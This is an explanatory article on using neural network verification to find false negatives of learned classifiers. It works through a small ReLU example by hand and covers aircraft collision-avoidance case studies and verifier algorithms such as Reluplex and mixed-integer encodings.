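# Finding the false negatives of a learned classifier with neural network verification

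## What is a false-negative region, and what does verification add to testing?

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, positive and negative. A false negative is a positive input that the classifier labels negative, such as a collision course that a warning system treats as clear. When the classifier is a neural network that learned from examples, nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and its false negatives can lie anywhere among the possible inputs. Developers usually look for them by testing, which means running the network on many inputs with known labels and counting the mistakes. Neural network verification methods use mathematics to analyze every input in a stated set at once. A verifier tries either to find an input in the set that the network gets wrong or to prove that there are none.

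Yel, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Assured runtime monitoring and planning*, applied the idea to learned safety monitors for drones, which are used because the exact alternative, computing every state the drone could reach, is hard to run in flight. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied it to text safety classifiers, which guard language models against harmful prompts.

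### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the layer before it produced. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the step at layer i as

z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input x. The weight matrix W_i and the bias vector b_i hold numbers that training has fixed. The activation function σ_i then bends the result, and without it the whole stack of layers would collapse into one linear formula. Much of the verification literature deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is a patchwork of linear formulas: which formula applies to an input depends on which of the ReLUs are at zero there. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot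 of it. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, count more than 60,000 parameters in a small network for handwritten digits.

A classifier with two classes needs only one output number, the score f(x). A common rule is to pick a threshold θ and label x positive if f(x) ≥ θ and negative otherwise. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule for networks that predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a given time. A correctly labeled input is a true positive or a true negative, according to its label. A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative input that the network labels positive. A false negative, or miss, is a positive input that it labels negative.

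The two errors rarely do equal harm. A false alarm from a collision monitor causes an unnecessary manoeuvre, whereas after a miss nothing reacts to the danger. Phan and colleagues state the usual view that, in safety-critical uses, a low rate of misses matters more than a low rate of false alarms. In other settings, such as spam filtering, the order can reverse, because most people would rather see some spam than lose a real email. Lowering θ trades misses for false alarms, since more inputs, including harmless ones, then reach the threshold.

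Let P be the truly positive set, meaning all inputs that ought to get the positive label, whatever the network outputs for them. The false-negative region is the part of P where the score falls short:

{x in P : f(x) < θ}.

Determining whether a given x belongs to P requires an oracle, a procedure outside the network that gives the correct label. Phan and colleagues use a simulator for deterministic systems and, for others, a model checker, a program that works out from a mathematical model whether the system can reach an unsafe state. The false-negative region depends only on f, θ and P. How often a deployed system encounters that region also depends on which inputs it receives, so the miss rate that a test estimates reflects both the region and the distribution of inputs.

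### An example that can be solved by hand

The example network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs fill the unit square. The truth is positive when x1 + x2 ≥ 1, which is the half of the square on and above the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.7), with θ = 0.1.

The first ReLU tracks the truth. The second is a flaw, which pulls the score down when x1 is large.

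When x1 ≤ 0.7, the second ReLU is zero, so the score is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9). This score is at least 0.1 exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so the network makes no mistakes on this part of the square.

For x1 > 0.7 the network subtracts 2(x1 − 0.7), a positive amount. The score can then reach 0.1 only if the first ReLU exceeds 0.1, which requires x1 + x2 > 1. Every input that gets the positive label is therefore truly positive, and the network has no false positives anywhere. On the truly positive inputs with x1 > 0.7 both ReLUs are active, and the score simplifies to

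f(x) = x1 + x2 − 0.9 − 2x1 + 1.4 = x2 − x1 + 0.5.

This is below 0.1 when x2 < x1 − 0.4. The false-negative region is thus the set of points in the square with x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x2 < x1 − 0.4, a triangle with corners (0.7, 0.3), (1, 0) and (1, 0.6). Its side along x1 = 1 has length 0.6 and the opposite corner lies 0.3 away, so its area is ½ × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. The positive half of the square has area 0.5, and the network misses 18% of it. (Points on the upper edge, where x2 = x1 − 0.4, score exactly 0.1 and get the positive label. The region excludes that edge, which makes no difference to the area.)

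| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 | Truth | Score | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | negative | 0 | negative | true negative |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 1.3 | positive | 0.4 | positive | true positive |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 1.5 | positive | 0.2 | positive | true positive |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 1.2 | positive | −0.1 | negative | false negative |

Moving the threshold does not repair this network. Its lowest score in the square is −0.5, at the corner (1, 0), which is truly positive, so a threshold low enough to catch that corner labels the entire square positive. A repair has to target the triangle specifically, which requires knowing where it is.

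### What random testing leaves open

Testing would easily find the example network's false negatives, since about 270 of 3,000 inputs drawn evenly from the square would land in the triangle. Phan and colleagues divide the misses by all test samples, which gives a false-negative rate of 9% here, but dividing by the positive samples alone gives 18%.

Random testing can easily miss a small false-negative region. Replacing 0.7 with a number c in the second ReLU gives, by the same derivation, a triangle of area (1 − c)². With c = 0.99, the area is 0.0001, or 0.01% of the square. A random sample misses that triangle with probability 0.9999, so 3,000 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. A tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

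A clean test still carries information, and medical statisticians worked out how much. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, consider a trial in which none of n patients suffers a given side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no event is (1 − π)^n. The upper confidence limit is the π at which this chance drops to α, which gives

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n).

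For n = 3,000 and α = 0.05 the limit is 0.0998%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is at most about 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut, 3/n, which gives the same figure and is known to drug-safety specialists as the rule of 3. The 0.01% region is well below this limit, so the clean test is consistent with the hidden triangle. Carter and Woolson also repeat an older caution that observing zero false negatives in a diagnostic test can lead to unreasonable optimism, particularly in small samples.

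The bound has two limitations that more careful statistics would not fix. The first is that it does not show where the misses are. A miss probability under 0.1% could come from a thousand tiny, scattered regions or from one contiguous region, so a developer who wants to retrain the network or add a guard around the weak spot cannot tell from the bound where to do it.

The estimate from testing also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose that in the version with c = 0.99 a sensor sticks and holds x1 at 1, while x2 still varies evenly. The network then misses every input with x2 < 0.02. These make up 2% of inputs, twenty times the limit that the clean test seemed to establish. Because the estimate depends on how inputs are drawn, Phan and colleagues offer three ways of drawing samples, one of which weights each state by the estimated probability that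 the system visits it. This weighting makes the estimate fit the expected use better, but the estimate no longer applies when the system departs from that use, as in the extreme case where an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Verification queries and their answers

A network's input space is effectively infinite, as Liu and colleagues point out, so nobody can check it point by point, but a verifier can work on whole sets of inputs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification query as a network f, a set of inputs, and a set of outputs that usually describes undesired behaviour. The verifier checks whether any input in the first set produces an output in the second. To look for false negatives, one takes P or part of it as the input set and all scores below θ as the output set.

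The answer SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists. That input is a counterexample, in this case a false negative. UNSAT is the desired answer because it means that the network labels every input in the set positive. Some authors, including Liu and colleagues, instead state the desired property and report whether the network satisfies or violates it. The field's annual contest, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, asks whether a counterexample exists and sets a time limit for every query.

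On the example network, a query over the whole positive half of the square returns SAT, perhaps with the counterexample (0.9, 0.3). A query over the truly positive inputs with x1 ≤ 0.7 returns UNSAT. The proof is the three-line argument given above for that part of the square, and it covers infinitely many inputs. Together, the two results show that the network has false negatives and that all of them have x1 > 0.7, whatever distribution the inputs follow.

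A verifier's answers do not give the size of the false-negative region. A counterexample could come from a triangle that fills 9% of the square or from one that fills a billionth of it, so a SAT answer alone is no evidence that misses are common. Testing is better for estimating how common they are. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between risk, the probability of misclassification averaged over the distribution of inputs, and the safety of an individual decision, which requires the label to stay the same throughout a region around one input. A network can have a low risk and still fail on a particular region.

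A SAT answer is also easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer. To check SAT, one runs the network on the counterexample and reads the score, as Elboher and colleagues note, and then gets the true label from the oracle. An UNSAT answer is a claim about every input in the set and comes with no counterexample, so one has to check the reasoning that led to it.

A verifier can also return a third result, "unknown". Many verifiers save time by computing rough limits on the score instead of its exact range. For example, every input is truly positive in the box with x1 between 0.7 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.45 and 0.6. The first ReLU is at least 0.25 in this box and the second is at most 0.1, so the score is at least 0.25 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.05. This limit is below the threshold of 0.1, so it neither proves nor rules out a miss. The lowest actual score in the box is 0.15, so the box contains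 no miss. The rough limit is too low because it combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, which occurs at x1 = 0.7, with the largest value of the second, which occurs at x1 = 0.8, and no single input has both.

A verifier is sound if it never returns UNSAT when a counterexample exists, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Liu and colleagues also require a complete verifier's "violated" answers to be correct. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, glosses soundness as "No False Positives" and completeness as "No False Negatives". Those phrases refer to the verifier's errors, not the classifier's false negatives.

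For safety purposes, soundness comes first, because an unsound verifier can certify a region that contains misses, while an incomplete one leaves some queries open and the user knows which. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues report reflect this: a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. Incorrect results are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore included a benchmark named SoundnessBench, in which every query has the answer SAT and standard search methods struggle to find some of the counterexamples. A verifier that returns UNSAT on any of these queries very likely has a bug.

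Even a flawless verifier checks only the input set that the user specifies in the query. In the example network, that set is exact because one inequality defines the correct label. Huang and colleagues observe that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the standard is the label a human would give. They therefore assume that all images within some small distance of a correctly labelled image belong to the same class, and all their guarantees depend on this assumption.

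## How can the inputs that are truly positive be described to a verifier?

A verifier takes a network's weights and constraints on its inputs and outputs. Neither contains the correct label of any input. For the example network, the inequality x1 + x2 ≥ 1 defines the correct label, but for most classifiers nobody can supply such an inequality. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that a number of people in the field consider specification harder than verification.

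The constraints also have to take a form that the verifier accepts. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that off-the-shelf tools accept only linear constraints, which compare weighted sums of the variables. The boundary between safe and dangerous flight is curved, so even someone who knows its exact formula has to approximate it with straight pieces. The set in the query then differs a little from P, and the usefulness of the verifier's answer depends on whether that set leaves out part of P or includes inputs outside it.

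### Sets that are too small or too large

Let P− be a set that lies inside P, and let P+ be a set that contains all of P. Then

{x in P− : f(x) < θ} ⊆ {x in P : f(x) < θ} ⊆ {x in P+ : f(x) < θ}.

The set in the middle is the false-negative region. A counterexample in P− belongs to it, so it is a real false negative. UNSAT over P+ means that the set on the right is empty, so the middle one is empty too. After UNSAT over P−, the part of P outside P− may still contain false negatives, and a counterexample in P+ but outside P− may be truly negative.

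Suppose the owner of the example network does not know exactly where the true diagonal runs, only that inputs with x1 + x2 ≥ 1.05 are positive and inputs with x1 + x2 < 0.95 are negative. Then P− is the set with x1 + x2 ≥ 1.05, and P+ is the set with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.95.

| Set in the query | θ | Answer | What follows for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P− | 0.1 | SAT, e.g. (0.9, 0.3) with score −0.1 | a real false negative |
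| P− with x1 ≤ 0.72 | 0.1 | UNSAT | misses remain possible; (0.72, 0.3) scores 0.08 and is one |
| P+ with x1 ≤ 0.7 | 0.1 | SAT, e.g. (0.4, 0.57) with score 0.07 | nothing; this input is in fact negative |
| P+ with x1 ≤ 0.7 | 0.05 | UNSAT | no false negative with x1 ≤ 0.7 |

The proof in the last row needs the lower threshold. At θ = 0.1 the network's boundary on this side of the square coincides with the true diagonal, so the network correctly labels the strip just below the diagonal negative, and the query over P+ returns SAT. At θ = 0.05 the network labels that strip positive, so the proof succeeds, but the network raises false alarms wherever x1 + x2 lies between 0.95 and 1. Any proof over P+ requires the network to label every input in P+ positive, including those that are truly negative, so a tighter P+ forces fewer false alarms.

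If a counterexample falls between the two sets, the owner can ask an oracle for its label. The label settles that input but not the query, since other counterexamples may exist.

### Equations of motion

A description of P based on physics can cover whole sets of inputs, whereas a simulator labels one state at a time. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used such a description for VerticalCAS, a simplified research system that tells a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder, by climbing or descending. VerticalCAS is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, a collision avoidance system for commercial aircraft. The nine advisories in VerticalCAS include "clear of conflict", which requires no action, "do not climb", "do not descend", and climbs or descents of at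 least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute.

The previous advisory limits what the system may advise next, so there are nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The inputs are the intruder's relative altitude h, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and τ, the seconds until the horizontal distance between them falls to 500 feet. The system has to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

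An advisory sets a target vertical speed v and an acceleration a. If the aircraft starts with vertical speed v0 and obeys, its change in altitude after t seconds is

a·t²/2 + v0·t, until t = (v − v0)/a,

v·t − (v − v0)²/(2a), from then on.

An aircraft in level flight that is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. It reaches its target speed after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and then climbs in a straight line, gaining 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds in total. If an intruder stays at the original altitude, the advisory alone therefore avoids it only when τ is larger than about 5.6 seconds.

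The system can change its advice every second, so an advisory need not be safe for the whole encounter. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) determined the geometric configurations in which ACAS X advice is safe, and Julian and colleagues took the idea of a "safeable" advisory from this work. An advisory is safeable if, after the pilot obeys it for one second, the system can still prevent a collision by issuing either its strongest reversal or its strongest continuation. A system that gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists will always avoid an intruder that starts in the safeable region. An error is therefore a state in which the network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one was available.

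The verifier in the study, Reluplex, handles ReLU networks and linear constraints, and the unsafeable regions have curved edges. Julian and colleagues changed them in several steps:

- The horizontal closing speed is not an input of the network, so they assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation once they lose it.
- They divided the aircraft's own vertical speed, which runs from −100 to 100 feet per second, into 100 intervals and used the worst speed in each.
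- They replaced each parabola with line segments, choosing chords or tangents so that the unsafeable region grew.
- They cut the result into slices, each with a lower and an upper limit on τ and one straight line below and above in h.

Because the first three steps enlarge the unsafeable region, the queries covered a P+ set. For each slice, Reluplex searched for an input where the unsafeable advisory had the highest of the network's nine outputs.

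The 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine threads and produced 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4% of the queries. (Julian and colleagues print 9.14%, apparently with two digits swapped.) Adding up their counts by advisory shows that the network advised "clear of conflict" in 2,605 of these, about two thirds. These are the false negatives in the strict sense, if a state is positive when it calls for an alert. "Clear of conflict" is then the negative label, and the score can be the highest alert output minus the "clear of conflict" output, with θ = 0. In the other 1,352 cases the network issued the wrong alert.

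When the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", counterexamples were most common at about τ = 7 seconds. In one plotted case, the network gave "clear of conflict" over a large area at low τ and small h, where a collision is imminent. Julian and colleagues suggest using such cases to refine both the policy and the network.

Many other counterexamples lay on the border between two advisories, partly because of the specification. The region where a climb is unsafeable and the region where a descent is unsafeable can meet at a single point, and the network passes only if it switches advisories exactly there. A learned approximation will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues call this requirement too strict and propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network a small zone in which to switch.

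They also tested whether the straight segments had created spurious counterexamples. For the network that follows "clear of conflict", they ran 143,048 further queries, with segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds long, once with the unsafeable region slightly too large and once with it slightly too small. Every setting gave 1,476 counterexamples. This is close to a direct comparison of P+ with P−, and suggests that the linearisation did little harm, probably because most counterexamples lie near straight parts of the boundary. The comparison did not test the other worst-case assumptions. The raw count of counterexamples means little, because it depends on the number of slices. Each slice yields at most one, so the count rose from 456 in the main run, for the same previous advisory, when the region was divided into more slices.

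Linearisation did matter in a later analysis by Teuber and colleagues. They started from a model of the aircraft for which others had already proved a set of permitted actions safe, and derived the constraints on the network from that proof. If a sound verifier returns UNSAT for these constraints, the combined system is safe for an unlimited time, as far as the model is right. Because the constraints contain polynomials, the tool first uses linear approximations to find regions of possible counterexamples, then checks exactly whether each region contains a genuine one.

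For intruders in level flight, the VerticalCAS network that follows "do not descend" passed, and the one that follows "do not climb" passed after the exact check removed spurious counterexamples. The six networks that follow climb or descent advisories failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one failure, the network reverses a climb into a descent, causing a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, so its two proofs of safety do not rule out missed alerts.

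### An existing lookup table

Sometimes the network replaces an older system whose outputs can serve as ground truth. ACAS X stores its logic in a large table computed by dynamic programming, and engineers want a network because the table strains the memory of certified avionics. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a VerticalCAS table with 36.4 million states. For intruders in level flight, nine small networks reduced the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. P would then be the set of states for which the table gives an alert.

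The table, however, has values only at grid points. Its 65 altitudes span 16,000 feet, so neighbouring altitudes are an average of 250 feet apart, which is more than the 100-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. Julian and Kochenderfer assign each input between grid points the value of the nearest one. A verifier could treat the box around each grid point as an input set, but the edges of P would then follow the grid and have no physical meaning. Some of the disagreements in the remaining 5.1% may be harmless, and the network may even be right in some of them.

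The table can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al.) examined a version of the real ACAS X and found cases in which its advice conflicted with the paper's safety theorem. A network that copied such advice perfectly would have no false negatives measured against the table, but would still endanger aircraft.

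Instead of using the table, experts can write down a few properties that any sensible system should have, such as advising a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer regard these as sanity checks, because a network can satisfy all of them and still steer the aircraft into a collision a few seconds later.

### The neighbourhood of a labelled point

Where no equations or tables exist, researchers usually assume, as Huang and colleagues do for images, that every input within some small distance ε of a labelled input shares its label. A network that gives the same label throughout this neighbourhood is called locally robust there. The neighbourhood of a positive input serves as P− if ε is small enough.

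In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) applied this to a classifier that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs are the vehicles' relative position in two dimensions, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and the rotation speeds of both. A simulator labelled 3,000 random examples, half of them collisions. Ehlers drew a safety margin around each vehicle and discarded all cases in which only the margins overlapped, so that either label was acceptable for a near miss. The discarded cases form a band like the one between P− and P+.

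The network had 40 linear nodes, a layer of nodes that each pass on the largest of four inputs, 19 ReLUs, and two outputs. In 86 of 100 attempts, training produced a network that classified every example correctly. For each of the first 100 examples, Ehlers looked for the largest ε at which all inputs within ±ε keep the label. He used binary search between 0 and 0.05, to a precision of 0.002, which takes five queries per example, or 500 in all.

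Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) report in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that 172 queries were SAT and 328 were UNSAT. They also drew ten billion random inputs for each query, but found no counterexample in eight of the SAT cases.

The 172 SAT answers are not an error rate, because the halving procedure enlarges ε after each success until the label changes, and so produces SAT answers by design. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that some of the queries lie extremely close to the border between SAT and UNSAT. The count also includes neighbourhoods of non-colliding examples, although only neighbourhoods of colliding examples can reveal a missed collision. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) explains that each query compares the network's label with the one it gives at the centre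 of the neighbourhood. A counterexample therefore shows that the label changed, but running the simulator on it would be needed to determine whether the vehicles still collide.

One problem with a neighbourhood that is too large is that it can contain truly negative points. For example, the point (0.5, 0.55) is truly positive, but a box of radius 0.05 around it contains (0.46, 0.51), which is truly negative. The example network correctly labels this second point negative, but the query reports it as a counterexample.

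The other error is worse for anyone looking for false negatives. The network correctly labels the point (0.85, 0.1) negative. In the box of radius 0.1 around it, the score never exceeds −0.05, so a verifier returns UNSAT and certifies the network as robust. Yet the box contains (0.9, 0.15), which is truly positive. The network should have changed its label inside the box, so the certified region includes a group of false negatives.

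Image classifiers make this second error too. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports an experiment on 100 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The researchers altered each image so that a person would see a different digit but the model's prediction would stay the same, then asked people whether the digit had changed. One classifier built to resist small changes agreed with people on 38% of the successful alterations, compared with 54% for an ordinary baseline.

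*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found the same tendency across several models, using 40 human evaluators. People are hard to replace in such experiments. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the earlier algorithm for making these images did not label them correctly, so the paper uses human labels instead.

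### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

A verifier can return a counterexample that satisfies the constraints but that no expert would call a mistake. For example, a slightly altered 0 may look just as much like a 6, so classifying it as a 6 is not an error. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. The paper uses "false positive" to mean a counterexample for which an expert would accept the network's decision as reasonable, not a classifier's false alarm.

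The verifier αβ-CROWN searched for counterexamples near 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with three networks for each set. Experts could not look at thousands of images, so an ensemble of other classifiers replaced them, with nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label is acceptable for an image if about 30% of the ensemble chooses it, so an ambiguous image can have several acceptable labels. A counterexample is genuine if the network's label is not one of the acceptable labels.

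Afzal and colleagues report that 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones were not genuine. These figures match only the first network in each group, at the smaller ε for MNIST. Their full counts give 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

They then inspected the counterexamples of those two networks by eye. They judged 79 of the 695 for MNIST acceptable, which is 11.4%, although the paper also gives 12.86%. The ensemble had found only 35 of those 79. For CIFAR-10 they accepted 35 of 615, of which the ensemble had found eight. The ensemble is therefore a poor substitute for an expert and makes the problem look smaller than it is. Even so, nearly nine in ten of the inspected MNIST counterexamples were real errors.

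The specification can also account for ambiguity from the start. Afzal and colleagues changed the query to allow any label that the ensemble accepts for the original image. On the same MNIST network, the verifier now returned 682 counterexamples, and people judged 22 of them (3.2%) acceptable. For a binary classifier, an oracle that may answer "either" gives both approximations of P. P− contains the inputs it labels only positive, and P+ also includes those it labels "either". If the oracle is an ensemble, its mistakes carry over to both sets.

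### A second learned model

A neighbourhood covers only inputs close to known examples. Some safety requirements concern a whole category, such as all images in which the road bends sharply to the right, and nobody can write that category as inequalities over pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed learning the description. They worked on a network from Audi that takes camera images and computes the next point and orientation for a car to follow. The network was required never to suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

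People first label images according to whether the road bends to the right. A second, small network, the characteriser, then learns to predict these labels. It does not take the image as its input, but the values that the main network computes in a layer close to its output. The verifier analyses only the part of the main network after this layer and looks for layer values at which the characteriser reports a right bend and the main network suggests far left. This also keeps the problem small, since the verifier can skip the millions of pixels and most of the layers. (Kezins and colleagues likewise build regions from internal representations, in their case of text.)

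The verifier also needs limits on the layer values, because many combinations of values correspond to no real image. Cheng and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images, and in some cases also the differences between neighbouring neurons. A proof within these limits applies only while the values stay inside them, so the car needs a monitor that warns when a value leaves the recorded range.

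The characteriser must classify all its training images correctly, and the proof assumes that it is then correct on every possible image. If it is not, the set it describes is neither a P− nor a P+. The set may include images without a right bend, which can lead to spurious counterexamples, and it may omit images with one (the characteriser's false negatives), which the proof then ignores. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such an omission γ and conclude that the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the main network is also safe on the characteriser's training images. Estimating γ requires testing the characteriser on a sample of images, so the guarantee again depends on the choice of sample.

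Using images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather, Cheng and colleagues proved conditionally that the network never suggests steering far left in a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right bend, and they suspect that the network's own limitations are the cause. For some properties, such as the presence of vehicles in adjacent lanes, they could not train a usable characteriser, as the results were hardly better than chance. They attribute this to layers near the output discarding information that the output does not need. Verification from such a layer is then impossible for that property, so they suggest looking for counterexamples by collecting more images or perturbing existing ones.

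## How does a verifier decide whether a set of inputs contains a false negative?

Once a user has described a set of truly positive inputs with linear constraints, the verifier checks whether the lowest score in that set is below the threshold. If it is, the input with that score is a false negative. Otherwise, the set contains none. This would be easy if the score were linear, because good solvers for linear programming (minimising a linear formula under linear constraints) have existed for decades. But the score of a ReLU network is not linear, because every ReLU bends at zero. Verifiers differ mainly in how they handle these bends.

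### Case splitting

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. If the verifier assumes a state for every ReLU, the network computes a single linear formula, and the assumptions are linear inequalities. As Ehlers describes, each combination of states then gives a linear program.

The example network has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations. On the truly positive set, x1 + x2 is at least 1, so the input of the first ReLU, x1 + x2 − 0.9, is at least 0.1 and this ReLU is always on. Two cases remain:

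- If the second ReLU is off, then x1 ≤ 0.7 and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.9. A score below 0.1 would require x1 + x2 < 1, which contradicts the description of the set. This case is infeasible.
- If the second ReLU is on, then x1 ≥ 0.7 and the score is x2 − x1 + 0.5. Its lowest value is −0.5, at (1, 0), and the inputs that score below 0.1 form the triangle found earlier.

The verifier returns SAT with the counterexample (1, 0). In this small network, the second case describes the entire false-negative region because that region lies within a single linear piece.

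A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, and for N = 300 that is about 2 × 10^90. Ehlers reduces the number the verifier must check by testing partial combinations. If the linear program is infeasible with ten of 300 ReLUs fixed, no choice for the other 290 can make it feasible, so the verifier can skip all 2^290 combinations of those. His solver also looks for the few fixed ReLUs that caused the infeasibility and records them so it never tries that combination again.

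### Reluplex

Reluplex, the verifier that Julian and colleagues used for their aircraft queries, splits a ReLU only after steps that take less computation have failed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds the verifier on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Simplex starts from trial values for all variables and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function.

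A verifier could search the example network for a truly positive input with a score of at most 0. The first ReLU is always on, so the verifier needs variables only for the second ReLU's input, t = x1 − 0.7, and output, y. The score is x1 + x2 − 0.9 − 2y.

1. The search starts at (0.5, 0.5), where t = −0.2, y = 0 and the score is 0.1, which is too high.
2. Raising y to 0.05 brings the score down to 0, but y no longer matches t, since the ReLU of −0.2 is 0.
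3. Setting t to 0.05 repairs the pair. This makes x1 = 0.75, and keeping x1 + x2 at 1 makes x2 = 0.25.

All constraints now hold, and (0.75, 0.25) is a false negative with score 0. The search found it without splitting any ReLU.

Such repairs can also repeat without making progress, so Reluplex splits a ReLU after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the limits on other variables, which can show that further ReLUs must be on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. When the search reaches a contradiction, Reluplex finds the split that caused it and undoes every later split at once.

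The Reluplex paper tests its verifier on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a drone collision avoidance system that advises turns. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Two of the ten properties concern missed alerts and require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex returned UNSAT for both properties on all 42 networks to which they apply, meaning that no input in the specified sets violates them. Proving one of the two properties took 7.8 hours and 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 splits per network. The worst-case running time remains exponential because the problem is NP-complete.

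### The mixed-integer encoding

Another approach hands the whole query to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. If the ReLU's input t always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the output y has to satisfy

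y ≥ 0, y ≥ t,

y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

With a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and y ≥ t then requires t ≤ 0. With a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ t, so y must equal t. In each case, the limits l and u make the other case's inequality too loose to restrict y.

For the second ReLU of the example network, t = x1 − 0.7 lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The constraints become y ≥ 0, y ≥ x1 − 0.7, y ≤ 0.3a and y ≤ x1 − 0.7a. The solver minimises x1 + x2 − 0.9 − 2y subject to these constraints and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and finds a minimum of −0.5 at (1, 0) with a = 1. The first ReLU doesn't need a variable like a because it is always on.

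The time a query takes depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues studied a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, of which on average only 121 were undecided, meaning they could change state within the small neighbourhood of an image being checked. A query took 3.5 seconds on average. Another network with the same architecture but different training had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds.

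The limits l and u also have to be tight. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average time for the network that had taken 3.5 seconds rose to 77 minutes. This may help explain two results that seem to conflict. Katz and colleagues tested eight simple satisfiable queries, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight. On a different task with small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found their own mixed-integer verifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

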